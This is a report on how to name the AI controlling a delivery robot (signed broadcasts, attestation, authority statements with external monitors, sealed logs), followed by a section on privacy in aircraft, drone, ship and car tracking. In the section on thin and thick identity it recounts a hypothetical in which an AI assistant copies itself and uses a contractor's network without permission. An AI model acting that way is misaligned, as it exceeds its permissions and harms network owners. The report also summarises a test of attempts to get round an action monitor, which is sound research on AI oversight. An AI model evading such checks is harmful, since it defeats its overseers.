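A signature still helps an investigator prove who sent a false statement about the AI, even though it can't prevent one. Suppose a company's robot broadcasts a signed message that a remote worker is steering, and the company's logs later show that nobody was. The company can't plausibly claim that a stranger sent the message unless it also admits that it lost control of its signing key.

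## How to name the AI in control

A signature can show which company sent a claim about the AI, but someone still has to decide what the claim should contain. During an ordinary delivery, several programs and at least one person may affect where the robot goes, and "the AI in control" could mean almost any of those programs.

### One delivery, several controllers

Suppose robot 214, from a large delivery fleet, takes lunch from a café to a flat:

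- **12:00:** the robot sets off, with version 7.3 of its on-board software steering. Fleet software in a data centre has chosen the destination and route.
- **12:08:** roadworks block the pavement. The on-board software sends a picture to a larger AI model in the cloud, which recommends passing on the left.
- **12:10:** the robot stops across a wheelchair ramp and requests help.
- **12:12:** a remote worker takes over the steering for a minute, then hands it back.
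- **12:16:** at the customer's door, the robot installs version 7.4 and restarts.
- **12:18:** it heads home under version 7.4.

Someone who asks which AI was in control could get six different answers:

| Possible answer | On this trip | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the on-board model | A switch to another supplier |
| Model version | Version 7.3, then 7.4 | An update |
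| Configured agent | Version 7.3 with the operator's speed limit, map and rules | A change of settings |
| Running instance | The copy that has been running on robot 214 since it last started | A restart |
| Fleet software | The program that chose the route | The operator's own updates |
| Human who can override | The remote worker on duty | A change of shift |

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, separate similar layers and warn that confusing them leads to solutions that don't fit the problem. For example, two delivery companies could use the same model, but only one might forbid its robots to wait on wheelchair ramps. The model's name would not explain why the other company gets all the complaints.

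Otsuka and colleagues also describe login tokens that record a person and the AI agent acting for that person in separate fields. A robot's broadcast should likewise have separate fields for the operator and the controller, because the controller changes several times on this trip while the operator stays the same.

### From chat sessions to robots

The idea of giving each AI system its own identifier comes mainly from *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. The proposed ID combines a unique identifier with attributes such as the developer's description of the system and a list of past incidents. The identifier could consist of a system number, which changes when the underlying model changes, and an instance number.

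Chan and colleagues were thinking mainly of digital assistants, for which an instance is roughly one chat session. They left how to protect a self-driving car's ID from tampering to future work. They also recommended limited experiments instead of a universal requirement, starting where an AI can do the most damage, such as in large financial transactions.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a follow-up by Chan and others, adds ways to link an agent to a person and to certify facts about the agent. An intermediary could hold the person's name and release it only when necessary, much as drone registries do now.

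Companies have been slow to give AI agents their own identities, even in office software. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures of 21.9 percent for organisations that do so and 45.6 percent for those that run agents on shared keys. If ten agents share a key, nobody can tell from the key which of them acted.

The newest proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), defines AI agents broadly enough to cover drones and vehicles, and explicitly includes robots. It calls for a registry that links each agent to a legally responsible person or organisation. The paper argues that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Its architecture has not yet been tested in the real world, and the paper lists this testing among the open questions.

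### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two kinds of AI identity in *How to Count AIs*. *Thin* identity links an AI's action to a responsible human or company. *Thick* identity picks out the AI itself as a lasting unit with stable and coherent goals.

In one example, an AI assistant offers to speed up a user's slow home internet connection, and the user agrees. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in other companies' models, and the group uses a defence contractor's network without permission. When investigators arrive three months later, some of the programs no longer exist. Thin identity would lead the investigators to whoever started the programs, while thick identity would show which program, or group of programs with a shared goal, made the decision.

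Arbel and colleagues think the law will need both, because the owner of a capable AI cannot foresee or supervise everything it does. When an employee commits a violent crime, courts can punish the employee as well as the employer. Arbel and colleagues want similar penalties for AIs, which would work only if they affected the AI that caused the harm. They propose a new kind of company that AIs would run and humans would own. Every action on the company's behalf would need the company's digital certificate, and a public record would name the owners.

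This argument is weaker for pavement robots, at least for now. The operator can stop a robot, change its settings and pay for the damage, so thin identity gives the victim most of what they need. Disclosing owners would still be useful for robots, because it would make shell companies less of an obstacle.

The difficulties that Arbel and colleagues find in counting AIs arise on robot 214's trip. The cloud model comes from another company and may have run for only a few seconds. The fleet has hundreds of copies of version 7.3. The update replaces part of the robot's AI, and nothing in the software determines whether the result is the same AI or a new one. Because the robot has a body, a victim can at least point to the machine.

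How much anyone needs to know about the AI depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | Which identity | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about a blocked ramp | Thin | The operator, and a way to reach it |
| Police stop | Thin | The operator, and whether a human is steering now |
| Recall | Some of both | The software version and settings, and every operator that uses them |
| Research | Mostly thick | Versions, settings and handovers over many trips |

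Recalls and research require a way to tell one AI from another, but not thick identity in the full sense, because a software version can be faulty whether or not it has coherent goals. Suppose 40 companies each run 50 robots on version 7.3, and a fault causes one robot in 50 to hit somebody each month. Each company has one collision a month and may attribute it to chance. Anyone who can group the reports by version will find 40 collisions a month involving version 7.3.

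### What the broadcast would contain

Suppose the robot broadcasts the compact message described earlier, with its controller type, handover time and pointer. Record A describes version 7.3 and record B describes version 7.4:

| Time | Broadcast | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | On-board software, record A | The fleet software chose the route, so a complaint about the route concerns a different program |
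| 12:08 | On-board software, record A | The cloud model recommended the way round but does not appear |
| 12:10 | On-board software, record A | The robot is waiting for a person, although it appears to be driving itself |
| 12:12 | Remote human | The worker seems to have blocked the ramp, but the software stopped there |
| 12:13 | On-board software, record A | The worker may still be watching and able to step in |
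| 12:16 | Unknown | The robot is restarting normally but could seem faulty |
| 12:18 | On-board software, record B | Somebody whom the robot bumped at 12:09 may blame the wrong version |

The controller is hardest to name at 12:08. We can reasonably call the on-board software the controller if it can reject the cloud model's advice, but if it always follows that advice, the cloud model is choosing the route. Most systems probably fall in between, so "on-board software with outside advice" would be the most accurate description.

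When a remote operator takes over from an AI, the company has to decide which moment counts as the handover. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) breaks the process into steps, based on interviews with experts. The vehicle notifies a remote operator while bringing itself to a safe state. The operator connects, assesses the situation, takes over, and chooses whether to drive or only assist. After handing control back, the operator keeps monitoring for a while before disconnecting. The company could date the handover from the notification, the connection or the first steering command. The first steering command is best, because the operator has not moved the vehicle before then.

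Even "on-board software" can be misleading when a human is nearby. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes fieldwork on "staged autonomy", in which delivery robots seemed to navigate the streets unaided while human field operators quietly followed them. A broadcast naming an AI in control would have been accurate if the software was steering, but it would also have reinforced the false impression that the robot was operating without human help.

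Two bits can distinguish only four types of controller, too few for these cases. Three bits would allow eight: a human beside the robot, a remote human, on-board software alone, on-board software with outside advice, software running elsewhere, "unknown" and two spares. The spares would leave room for types not yet foreseen. Morabito and Tatipamula warn against standardising designs for AI agents before anyone understands their long-term effects, because widely used protocols are very hard to replace.

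No broadcast can fix the error at 12:18, because the victim's phone may not have recorded anything at 12:09. The operator or an investigator has to check a log to find which AI was in control at the time of the collision.

### Self-declared names

The easiest way to name the AI is to let the operator's software fill in the name and trust the result. The market for cloud models provides some evidence of how this can go wrong.

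Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested three unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. They compared patterns in the answers of eight models from each reseller with those of the official versions. Of the 24 models, eleven failed the check and three more differed substantially. On medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google's service and about 37 percent through the resellers.

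These resellers are a poor guide to how often licensed robot companies would lie, because most services in this market hide who runs them. But a robot company would face the same temptation to use a cheaper model than the one it names.

An accurate name can also be too vague. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, note that a cloud provider can change a model's weights, instructions or safety filters without changing its public name. OpenAI supplies a code that is supposed to help users notice such changes. Ristea and Mavroudis analysed 69,600 observations of this code over two months, covering six model names. They found that none of the names referred to a stable enough configuration, even those of dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed.

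In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout. If robot 214 had queried such a model at 12:08, its operator could have named the model correctly and still left investigators unsure which configuration had answered.

Regulators could test cloud models from outside. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by its pattern of tool choices, because tests based on its text can wrongly flag honest providers that add their own instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test to detect providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. Both methods rely on statistics from many requests, so they can show that a provider often substitutes models but not which model answered robot 214.

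### Software measurements and attestation

With attestation, a device provides signed, hardware-rooted evidence of which software it is running, so others do not have to rely on the operator's word. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that an ordinary credential is not enough because an agent can present a valid one while running a compromised model.

A typical system works like this:

1. **Measure:** as the robot starts up, it calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each piece of software before running it.
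2. **Accumulate:** a security chip combines each hash with the value already in one of its registers: *R*ₙ = *H*(*R*ₙ₋₁, hash of software *n*). The final value depends on every piece of software and on the order in which the robot loaded them.
3. **Sign:** the chip signs the final value together with a random number from whoever is checking. The random number prevents the robot from reusing an old result.
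4. **Compare:** an independent checker compares the value with the one that the approved software should produce.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, built a small prototype that ties this measurement to an agent's record of its actions. The checker returned "Attested" for the approved state, "Contested" when Sokolov changed the measurement representing the model, and "Expired" when he replayed an old result. It also rejected a forged record attached to a genuine measurement. The security chip was simulated in software and a short code stood in for the AI model, so the test shows that the steps work together, but not that the system would withstand an attack on a real robot.

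A bystander's phone cannot send the random number to a robot that only broadcasts. The registry could instead send it over the internet, then give the robot a signed result to broadcast, with an expiry time.

A bigger limitation is that attestation certifies what software a device has, but not what the device then computes, as *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) explains. At 12:12, robot 214 would still pass attestation as running version 7.3, even though a remote worker was steering it. A stronger method, *proof of execution*, also shows that a particular program ran on a given input and produced a given output. A robot could use it to link a steering command to the model that produced it, if the hardware were fast enough.

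Cloud models are harder to attest. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the documentation of four large providers in May 2026 and found that none offers attestation through its ordinary model service, although suitable secure hardware exists. It estimates that providers could comply with an attestation requirement within two to three years. Until then, robot 214's operator could prove which on-board software the robot had loaded, but not which cloud model had answered.

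If the developer releases version 7.4 before giving the checker its reference value, every robot that installs the update and correctly reports it will be marked "Contested". Attestation also requires trusting the chip's manufacturer and the checker, though neither has as much reason as the operator to hide a fault.

### The governable individual

Attestation identifies software, so the result changes whenever the software does. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, July 2026) argues that attestation is the wrong basis for identifying a robot that keeps learning, and proposes basing the robot's identity on a signed statement of its authority. The statement covers the robot's purpose, what it must not do, its abilities and kinds of memory, which bodies it may use, who may update it and how others can audit it. A hash of the statement is the public identifier.

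A monitor outside the AI intercepts each proposed action and checks its effect against the statement. The robot can learn new skills within its existing limits without approval, and its identifier stays the same. Any change that widens its authority, and any move to a new body or model supplier, needs the operator's signature and produces a new identifier. Robot 214 would keep its identifier at 12:16 if the update came from the same supplier and did not widen its authority.

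This kind of identifier suits a police officer who wants to know whether a robot has permission to be somewhere. It is less useful for a recall, because robots with the same identifier may run different software. An investigator would have to find the software version in the robot's audit record.

The evidence for the monitor comes from a software test with 32 attempts to get round it, such as reaching a forbidden file through an indirect path. A monitor that checked only the names of actions allowed 24 of the attempts. Two better ones allowed 16 and 8, and one that tracked what each action touched allowed none. This last monitor was developed after one type of attack in the test had defeated the earlier ones, so its result may not carry over to new kinds of attack.

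Qin and colleagues also tested two simpler alternatives. When they taught small models a specific rule, the models mostly became more cautious in general. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave identical answers on a 24-question test, so the test could not have revealed a switch from one to the other.

The paper admits that the monitor's guarantee depends on correctly working out the effect of every action, which nobody knows how to do when the possible actions are open-ended. No general method can work for every possible program. The paper suggests limiting the AI to actions whose effects a monitor can follow.

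Even a restricted action can have effects that are hard to judge on a pavement. A monitor can check that a command keeps a robot within its speed limit and delivery area, but predicting whether it will make a blind pedestrian step into the road would be much harder.

The proposal has other gaps. The operator holds the key that widens the robot's authority, so a careless operator could approve anything. The paper warns that signing could become a formality if it happens too often. It also discloses that its main example is a system its authors built, and says that no known demonstration has taken one robot through its whole working life under the scheme.

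### A short identifier and a sealed log

The fourth approach keeps the broadcast short and puts the details in a log. At every handover, the robot would record the time, its position, the old and new controllers, and the software version. It would also record each request to a cloud model and the model's answer. The log could identify remote workers by staff codes.

As in the drone protocol DRIP, a hash would link each entry to the one before it:

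*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

If the company later changed the entry for 12:08, every hash after it would change too. The company could still recalculate them all, so the robot would regularly send its latest hash to an outside body. If each robot sent one 32-byte hash a minute, a fleet of 1,000 would send only about 46 megabytes a day.

The robot could also broadcast the first eight bytes of its latest hash. This would increase the controller information from 11 bytes to 19, which still fits in a 25-byte message. Any phone that recorded the signed broadcast would then hold evidence against a rewritten log. To avoid detection, the company would have to find a false log whose hash begins with the same eight bytes, which would take as long as finding a substitute key for a DRIP identifier. The company also wouldn't know which broadcasts a bystander had saved.

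A sealed log can still contain false entries. If the robot's software records that a remote worker was steering when nobody was, the hashes will preserve that false entry. Sokolov compares an agent's own record to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes, and attestation to a flight recorder. People trust flight recorders because someone other than the airline builds and seals them, and independent investigators control who opens them. A regulator could similarly require a separate, attested logging unit that reads the steering commands directly.

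Investigators could also compare the robot's log with other records. The remote worker's computer would have its own record of the 12:12 session, and the cloud provider should have one of the 12:08 request. Anyone who wanted to lie convincingly about the cloud model would then need the provider's help.

Saving the cloud model's answer is important because investigators may not be able to reproduce it. Many models can give different answers to the same question, and the provider may have changed the model since.

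The evidence for this approach is indirect. Sokolov tested a made-up record on an emulated chip, and a robot's log would have to survive collisions, power cuts and lost connections. The approach is still the most promising of the four for tracing accidents, because it is the only one designed to record every handover. It would work best combined with attestation of the on-board software.

The four approaches would treat the main events of robot 214's trip quite differently:

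| Event | Self-declared name | Attestation | Governable individual | Identifier and log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud advice, 12:08 | Appears only if the operator includes it | Covers the on-board software only | Same identifier, if the statement allows that supplier | The log keeps the request and answer |
| Remote steering, 12:12 | Correct only if the operator's software reports it | Still passes, although the software is not steering | Same identifier, if the statement allows remote steering | The broadcast changes and the log keeps the time |
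| Update, 12:16 | Wrong until somebody changes the name | Needs a new reference value | Same identifier, if the update adds no powers | The pointer changes and the log keeps both versions |

### Helping attackers and confusing bystanders

Naming the AI could make a robot easier to attack. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that IDs could let attackers target particular agents and their users. For example, someone might discover that a certain printed pattern makes robots running version 7.3 of an AI stop. If robots broadcast their AI's version, a thief with a phone could pick out the vulnerable ones from across the street.

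Robots could instead broadcast a meaningless number that points to a registry entry, and the registry could restrict the exact version to investigators until the developer has fixed the flaw. Each robot would need a different number. If every robot on version 7.3 broadcast the same one, a thief who had identified one of them could recognise all the others. Eight bytes would allow more than enough numbers to give each robot a new one after every update.

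This protection is limited, because the thief could try the pattern on every robot that passes. It would also prevent independent researchers from grouping incidents by version using broadcasts alone. The registry could partly make up for this by publishing the number of incidents for each version after a delay.

Bystanders may also misunderstand the name. Chan and colleagues expect some people to ignore IDs and others to misread them, and they warn that trusting unreliable IDs too much could lead to false accusations. If an operator's settings cause a robot to block a ramp, a person who sees a famous model's name on their phone might blame the model's developer.

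Others might treat the name as a sign of quality. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites a study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, in which certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

Both problems are good reasons to keep the model's name off the bystander's screen, but not to leave it out of the record. At 12:10, the person at the wheelchair ramp would have more use for the operator's name, a message that the robot is waiting for a remote worker, and a button to report the blockage. The report could include the pointer automatically, so an investigator could find the software version later.

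## Privacy and physical safety of the people behind the machine

A machine that broadcasts its position usually also reveals where a person is. A private jet's track shows where its passenger has landed, a hobby drone transmits its pilot's position, and a delivery robot stops at its customer's door. Jet owners, drone pilots and ships' crews have objected to this for years. Some of the remedies they have tried would help with robots, and others would fail in the same ways they have for aircraft and ships.

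### Private jets

The Washington Post traced the 150,000 miles that Elon Musk's jet flew in 2018, according to Aviation Today's *FAA Privacy ICAO Program Gains Foothold, But Extent Limited Thus Far*. In 2020 Jack Sweeney, a Florida teenager, automated the tracking with ElonJet, a Twitter account that posted the jet's take-offs and landings. Musk offered Sweeney $5,000 to stop, later bought Twitter, and banned the account in December 2022.

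Musk said that a stalker in Los Angeles had followed a car carrying one of his children, and blamed accounts that posted live locations. The Washington Post reported that the encounter took place 26 miles from the airport, 23 hours after ElonJet had last located Musk's jet. Flight tracking could help a stalker wait outside a small airport for a particular jet to land, but this case is poor evidence that it helped one.

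One of the FAA's two privacy programmes for aircraft owners is a display-limiting list, which some tracking sites follow and others ignore. FAA's *ADS-B Privacy* states that the list does not affect the broadcast itself. Michel and Strohmeier point out in *Flying in Private Mode* that the list can even backfire, because anyone who compares a filtered site with an unfiltered one can pick out the aircraft whose owners asked for privacy.

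The other programme gives an aircraft a temporary 24-bit address that is missing from the public register:

1. The owner applies, with a recent report showing that the aircraft's ADS-B equipment works properly.
2. The FAA checks that it has no enforcement action open against the aircraft, then issues the address.
3. A private company supplies a call sign, so that the pilot does not have to use the registration number.
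4. The owner has the new address programmed into the transponder on the ground.
5. Within 30 days, the aircraft makes a flight that confirms the change.

The FAA keeps a record linking the address to the owner, and can identify the aircraft for the military, the Department of Homeland Security or local police. Owners can request another address after 20 days. At the rate it flew in 2018, Musk's jet would have covered about 8,200 miles in that time. Anyone who recognised it on one flight could have followed it on every other flight under the same address.

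### How patterns undo a new address

If a jet changes its address at a small airport when no other aircraft in the programme is there, an observer knows that the arriving and departing jets are the same one. If *k* similar aircraft, including the jet, change their addresses there over the same period, a guess has a 1 in *k* chance of being right. The chance of following the jet through *m* such changes is (1/*k*)ᵐ, so with two aircraft each time it falls to one in eight after three changes.

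Michel and Strohmeier used public tracking data from the programme's first five months, in 2020, to identify 14 enrolled aircraft. They also simulated a fleet of 100 aircraft and found that an observer could still follow an average of 69.2 percent of them after 100 days. They tested two improvements, which were giving aircraft a new address for every flight and changing every aircraft's address at the same time. One reduced the share to 44 percent after 100 days, and the other reduced it to under 1 percent after 42 days.

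The simulation reflects the programme's early rules, under which owners had to wait longer between addresses. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and planners, dates the 20-day interval to December 2024. More frequent changes help, but they cannot hide a jet that regularly flies between the same two quiet airports. Aircraft must also use their permanent addresses outside US-managed airspace. If a jet arrives in Boston under a temporary address and leaves for London under its permanent one, an observer can link the two addresses.

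Mistakes can undo the protection too. SpaceX tried the programme for Musk's jet, but FedScoop reported that its employees did not use it properly, and ElonJet kept tracking the aircraft. Identifiers also have to be unpredictable. *Analyzing Privacy Breaches in the Aircraft Communications Addressing and Reporting System (ACARS)* (2017) cites earlier work which found that, under ADS-B's standard method of randomising identifiers, anyone who knew one of an aircraft's identifiers could calculate the next ones.

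*Classi-Fly* (2019) concludes that random addresses would work best if every aircraft in the world used them. This is probably right, but universal use would also have hidden the FBI's surveillance aircraft from reporters, at least until someone noticed their circular flight paths. A surveillance aircraft can't easily disguise its purpose, because it has to circle to keep watching its target.

Some rich travellers have a simpler solution, which is to rent aircraft instead of owning them. Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury group LVMH, said in 2022 that the company had sold its jet and that he now rented aircraft, so nobody could see where he went. VistaJet, a charter company, offers its clients what it calls an "anonymous tail", according to Aviation Week's *Redacted*. The aircraft broadcasts normally, but its identity reveals little about who is on board because the passengers keep changing.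 Delivery robots already have this advantage because each one serves many customers.

### Hiding the owner's name

The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 lets private owners ask the agency to withhold their names and addresses from the public register. The U.S. Code now requires the FAA to offer a new aircraft address to owners who attest to a safety or security need. Those owners must also update the aircraft's registration number.

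Flying's *Thoughts on FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 and Data Privacy*, by a celebrity-jet tracker, argues that removing owners' names from the aircraft register will not stop tracking. Sweeney told Aviation Week that he relies on ADS-B data from more than 800 contributors as well as the register. If somebody has already linked Musk to an aircraft, removing the name does not undo that link.

The law is more likely to protect owners whom nobody is tracking yet. Previously, a stranger who saw a small plane overhead could look up its number and get the owner's home address, which few people would defend. The law also makes it harder for reporters to identify an aircraft's owner, though police can still ask the FAA. A register of robot operators could avoid this conflict by publishing each operator's name and a working contact, but never a private individual's home address.

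### Landing fees

Owners of light aircraft complain that the safety equipment they had to buy is now used to bill them. AIN's *Airports Using ADS-B Tracking To Assess Aircraft Fees Still Draws Ire* (2026) reports that more than 100 US airports have joined a billing programme that identifies aircraft, partly by ADS-B, and invoices their operators. Florida, Montana and Louisiana have restricted the practice. Louisiana's ban, from June 2026, covers privately operated aircraft under 12,500 pounds.

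The *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency (ALERT) Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which the House passed in April by 396 votes to 10, would go further. Section 105 would forbid anyone to use ADS-B data to identify aircraft of any weight for revenue without the owner's or operator's consent. It would also generally stop federal, state and local officials from opening a civil investigation based only on ADS-B data, according to *Consumer Group Targets ADS-B Billing Restriction in ALERT Act* (Ryan, 2026).

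Airports say they need the data to collect fees that pilots already owe. *Airports Object To ADS-B Landing Fee Limits In Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Todd Hauptli, who heads an association of airport executives, told senators in June that some pilots had threatened to switch off ADS-B to avoid paying. AOPA, the pilots' association, sees the same risk as an argument for the privacy clause. Its vice-president, Jim Coon, told AVweb that the clause would remove a reason not to use the technology (*House Passes ALERT Act*, 2026). Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, has said that ADS-B was never meant for collecting fees.

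Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, a campaign group, calls the clause "a tax break for the jet-set". This criticism fits the federal clause better than Louisiana's law, which excludes large jets. The group paid for a poll and chose its topic. At first, 36 percent of likely voters supported the clause and 25 percent opposed it. After the pollsters presented arguments on both sides, support fell to 28 percent and opposition rose to 49 percent. The poll mostly shows that few people had a settled view.

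It is unclear whether the clause will become law. The Senate's ROTOR Act did not contain it as of late October. Negotiators announced a combined bill on 7 December, but *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) describes the bill's safety provisions without mentioning fees. Both chambers still have to vote on the bill.

A robot scheme could easily run into the same dispute. If a city used the broadcasts to charge companies for every kilometre of pavement, companies would have a reason to transmit less. But copying Section 105 would be worse. If a disability group used the broadcasts to record a company's robots blocking ramps, officials could not investigate on that evidence alone. The law should list the permitted uses from the start, including complaints, accident investigations and any fees, so that nobody can say later that the purpose has changed.

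### Drone pilots in court

Jet owners mostly worry about their travel history, but a drone broadcasts its pilot's exact position to everyone nearby during the flight. Tyler Brennan and his racing-drone parts company, RaceDayQuads, challenged the Remote ID rule in the federal appeals court in Washington. They argued that it amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant, in violation of the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government.

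The court rejected the challenge in July 2022. It reasoned that a pilot flying a drone in the open air generally has no reasonable expectation of privacy in the drone's location or their own during the flight. The broadcast does not give the public the pilot's name, and the rule does not provide for storing the messages for officials to search later. Brennan had suggested that police might follow a pilot continuously or use the signal to find one in an otherwise private place. The court replied that none of this had happened or was about to happen, and that possible misuse was not enough to strike down the whole rule. It also rejected complaints about how the FAA had drafted the rule.

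The decision therefore leaves room for a later case about a particular use of the data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of a person's phone-location records, even though a phone company holds them. An archive of every Remote ID message, or of every robot that had stopped at somebody's home, would resemble those records more than a single broadcast does.

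### When a broadcast leads to the pilot

People have attacked drone pilots without using a radio signal to find them. In 2014 a woman on a Connecticut beach assaulted a teenager whose drone she had seen, and police charged her. Remote ID could help an angry neighbour find a pilot who is out of sight behind a house. It is unclear how often this happens. In *Remote Identification*, a guide for security staff, Adams and Zoldi warn that if people use the signal to harass law-abiding pilots, more pilots could ignore the Remote ID rule.

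The danger is much clearer in war. Drones made by DJI, the largest manufacturer, were already broadcasting the pilot's position in a signal called DroneID, and DJI sold a receiver, AeroScope, to police and airports. In March 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, complained that Russian forces were using AeroScope. DJI had described the signal as encrypted, but later admitted that it was not. In 2023, researchers in Germany showed that cheap radio equipment could decode it. Nobody has published a reliable count of the pilots who died because of the signal, but an enemy with artillery needs little more than a pilot's position to attack. Soldiers on both sides began using modified software that suppresses the signal.

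These soldiers used consumer drones in a way that identification rules were not designed for, so their experience is weak evidence about ordinary hobby flying. But it does show that the designers of a public signal cannot choose who receives it.

Most robots do not need to transmit a human's position. The person steering a robot remotely may be in another country, where a police officer standing near the robot could not talk to them in person. If they work from home, the broadcast would reveal their home address and help nobody. It would be enough for the robot to transmit that a human is steering it remotely and how to contact the company responsible.

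### Fishing grounds and frightened crews

A fishing captain's position can be a trade secret, since rivals can follow a boat to a good catch. Kroodsma and colleagues say satellites have made fishing grounds harder to keep secret, and suggest that publishing tracks after a delay would often ease the concern. They also suggest exceptions for areas with piracy or political instability.

The IMO's guidelines let a captain switch AIS off when broadcasting might endanger the ship. Many captains did so in the Red Sea after the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, began attacking ships in late 2023. The Houthis seized the car carrier Galaxy Leader in November 2023 even though its AIS was off, and they held its 25 crew members for 14 months. An attacker can also find a ship by radar, by eye or from its last reported course.

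A publication delay has the opposite weakness, because it protects a ship from somebody watching a website in another country but not from a pirate with a receiver. This matters less for fishing boats, because a rival close enough to receive the signal can often see the boat. Delivery companies might similarly complain that competitors could map their busiest streets. If aggregators published the tracks a week late, the companies would have some protection and researchers could still count blocked ramps.

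### Session identifiers for drones

A *session identifier* replaces a drone's serial number for one flight. The FAA can link it to the owner, but a neighbour who records two flights can't tell from the identifiers whether the same drone made both. The US rule allows session identifiers only on drones with Remote ID built in. According to Adams and Zoldi, add-on modules must send a serial number, so owners of older drones cannot use one.

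When the FAA issued the rule in 2021, it left how pilots would obtain session identifiers to a later policy. It is unclear whether an ordinary pilot can get one today. DRIP, the signed identifier system for drones, could supply them, because each new key produces a new identifier. The registry would have to endorse a new key before every flight.

Even a perfect session identifier would not protect a pilot from attack, because the drone would still transmit the control station's position. It would also give little privacy to someone who always flies from the same garden, since the position links the flights.

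### Rotating certificates for cars

Engineers have worked out a more thorough scheme for vehicle-to-vehicle radio, with which cars broadcast their position and speed about ten times a second to avoid collisions. The US design splits the power to identify a car between several bodies:

1. The car sends one public key to a registration authority, which knows which car it is.
2. The registration authority derives many more keys from it, shuffles them with keys from other cars, and sends them to a certificate authority.
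3. The certificate authority signs a certificate for each key without knowing which car it belongs to. It encrypts the certificates so that only the car can read them.
4. The car signs its messages with one certificate for about five minutes, then switches to another and changes its radio address at the same time.

Tracking a car would require employees of both the registration authority, who could identify the car but not its certificates, and the certificate authority, who could identify the certificates but not the car.

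The system also needs a way to exclude a car that sends false data. Two further bodies, called *linkage authorities*, each hold a secret seed for the car and replace it every week with a one-way function *H*:

*s*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*s*ᵢ)

Every certificate contains a number calculated from both linkage authorities' seeds for that week. To exclude a car from week 10 onwards, both authorities must publish their *s*₁₀. Other cars can then calculate *s*₁₁, *s*₁₂ and so on, and reject all the certificates that match. Nobody can calculate *s*₉ from *s*₁₀, so the car's earlier journeys stay private.

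The scheme protects drivers from insiders better than from people beside the road. The US design gives a car about 20 certificates a week, and the car switches between them every five minutes. Somebody who drives seven hours a week goes through 84 of these periods, so each certificate appears about four times, and a receiver near the driver's home would soon record repeats. On an empty road, an observer can also easily link a new certificate to the previous one, because a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves only 1.4 metres between messages.

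For robots, the most useful way to split the information would be between the company that runs a look-up service and the body that issues the identifiers. Neither could then assemble a complete history of a robot's trips without the other. But police requests would take longer to answer if they involved more bodies, and American police already had to wait up to two days for an answer from one.

### Encrypted and blurred Remote ID

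A drone using ARID (Anonymous Remote Identification) combines its real identity with a fresh random number and encrypts the result with the authorities' public key, so it needs no stock of identifiers. Only the authorities can decrypt the result, and because the random number changes each time, two messages from the same drone look unrelated. Common public-key encryption methods produce at least 32 bytes, which is too long for Remote ID's 20-byte identifier, so the encrypted identity has to go elsewhere in the broadcast.

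A drone could encrypt the pilot's position in the same way, so that police officers could find the pilot but a neighbour could not. But thousands of officers would need to be able to decrypt it, and one stolen account could expose every pilot in range. An online decryption service could limit and record each request, but it would fail where there is no connection.

Another option is to blur the pilot's position by adding a random error, but if the drone adds a new error to every message, an observer can average the errors out. Suppose the error is typically 100 metres in each direction and the drone sends one message a second. A ten-minute flight produces 600 positions, and averaging them reduces the error to about 100/√600, or four metres, which is close enough to find the pilot.

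Using the same error for every position broadcast during a flight stops observers from averaging it away. But after 25 flights from the same garden, the average is within about 20 metres of the true position. Rounding the position to a fixed grid is safer because the same garden always gives the same result, so averaging reveals nothing more. A grid square gives little protection in the countryside, where it might contain only one house.

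### A delivery from the pharmacy

Suppose robot 214 now works for a pharmacy and uses a fresh identifier for every trip, including the trip back. Somebody has placed receivers around the neighbourhood:

| Time | Identifier | Reported position | What the listener learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | K7 | Outside the pharmacy | A delivery has started |
| 18:20 | K7 | Stops outside 12 Mill Lane | The customer's address |
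| 18:23 | Q2 | Leaves 12 Mill Lane | The same robot is going back, since no other was there |
| 18:43 | Q2 | Outside the pharmacy | The trip is over |

Fresh identifiers hide the robot's history, since the listener never sees K7 or Q2 again, but the customer's privacy depends on the address. If a robot from the pharmacy stops at 12 Mill Lane every fourth Tuesday, somebody there probably has a repeat prescription. The robot has to go to the customer's door, just as a surveillance aircraft has to circle.

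The company could hide the pharmacy by starting trips from a depot that serves several shops. The customer's address is harder to hide. If the robot stopped reporting its position within 100 metres of the door, the listener would still see where the reports ended. Three trips from different directions would give three points on a circle centred on the customer's home.

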